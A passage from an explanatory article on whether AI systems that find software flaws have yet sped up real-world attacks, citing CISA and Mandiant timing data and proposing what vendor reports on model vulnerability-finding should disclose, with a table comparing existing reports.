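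So far, the public records don't show faster attacks. The US cybersecurity agency CISA lists flaws once it has reliable evidence that someone has used them in an attack. Among flaws listed within 90 days of publication, Lbath and colleagues found that the median delay between publication and listing was 2 to 5 days in every year from 2022 to 2026. Each year, 24% to 30% of these flaws were listed on or before the day of publication, with no trend. If AI had helped attackers find many more zero-days, that share should have risen, unless attacks on published flaws grew just as fast. Public attack code appeared slightly later in 2026, after a median of 5 days compared with 1 or 2 in earlier years.

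Most of the fall in the time between a patch and the first attack happened before AI systems were finding flaws in real software. The security company Mandiant estimates that this time averaged 63 days in 2018–2019, 5 days in 2023 and minus 7 days in 2025. The 2025 figure is negative because attacks typically began before the patch.

AI systems have shown much more capability in demonstrations than appears in the records of real attacks. Mythos Preview has written browser attacks within hours of a public patch. Lbath and colleagues can't tell whether attackers have yet to use such systems on a large scale or the catalogues are missing that use. The CISA figures for 2026 cover only flaws published up to mid-July, before OpenAI released Astra. They are good evidence that defences didn't suddenly collapse in the first half of the year, but only weak evidence about what came after.

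### What a credible report should state

Most of the disputes over AI and zero-days would be easier to settle if companies published a few more numbers with their successes. A report on a model's ability to find flaws should include:

- **Targets:** every program the model searched, including those where it found nothing. Lbath and colleagues also recommend publishing how many targets and reports each result comes from.
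- **Runs:** how many there were on each target, and how long each could last.
- **Cost:** the total for all runs and for the people who checked the results.
- **Failures:** false alarms, known flaws that the model missed, and attacks that didn't work.
- **Human help:** who chose the files, wrote the hints and built the harness.
- **Matching rule:** when two reports count as the same flaw.
- **Comparison:** what human experts or an older model found in the same code on a stated budget.

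Flaws need to be counted separately at each stage. Pesoli and colleagues distinguish a candidate report, which is unconfirmed, from a flaw that the maintainers have accepted, a flaw that an attacker could realistically use, and a working chain of several flaws. Combining these counts can make a system look far cheaper than it is. Suppose a model produces 1,000 candidates for $20,000 in fees, and an expert who costs $150 an hour spends two hours on each. If 400 are genuine, each genuine flaw costs $800, of which the model's fees are $50. If 100 are genuine, each costs $3,200. In both cases, an advertisement could quote $20 per "bug" by dividing the model's fees by all 1,000 candidates.

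None of the best-known reports includes everything on the list:

| Report | What it provides | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues on Mythos Preview | Runs and costs for two programs; an older model with one run per entry point | Repeated runs of the older model; human experts on the same targets |
| Mozilla on Firefox | Confirmed flaws by severity; some failed attempts | An older model in the same set-up; a human comparison |
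| OpenAI on Astra | An older model on 20 recent flaws | Failures and the experts' role in the browser and operating system tests; a human comparison |
| Galea Curmi and Wilde on 24 combinations of model and harness | Number of runs, discarded reports and a matching rule | A human comparison |
| Lin and colleagues on a university network | Ten professionals and several AI agents on the same target | Enough AI findings to compare rates |

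Galea Curmi and Wilde come closest in comparing AI systems with each other, and Lin and colleagues in comparing AI with people. Anthropic has also improved on its first announcement by letting independent firms check its results. They confirmed 90.6% of the 1,752 Mythos Preview findings they assessed. This is a good measure of false alarms, but it doesn't show how many flaws the model missed.

Companies have a good reason to withhold the details of flaws that maintainers haven't fixed yet. But the number of runs, the total cost, the rate of false alarms and an older model's score wouldn't help an attacker find a particular flaw, so a company could publish them on the day it announces a model.
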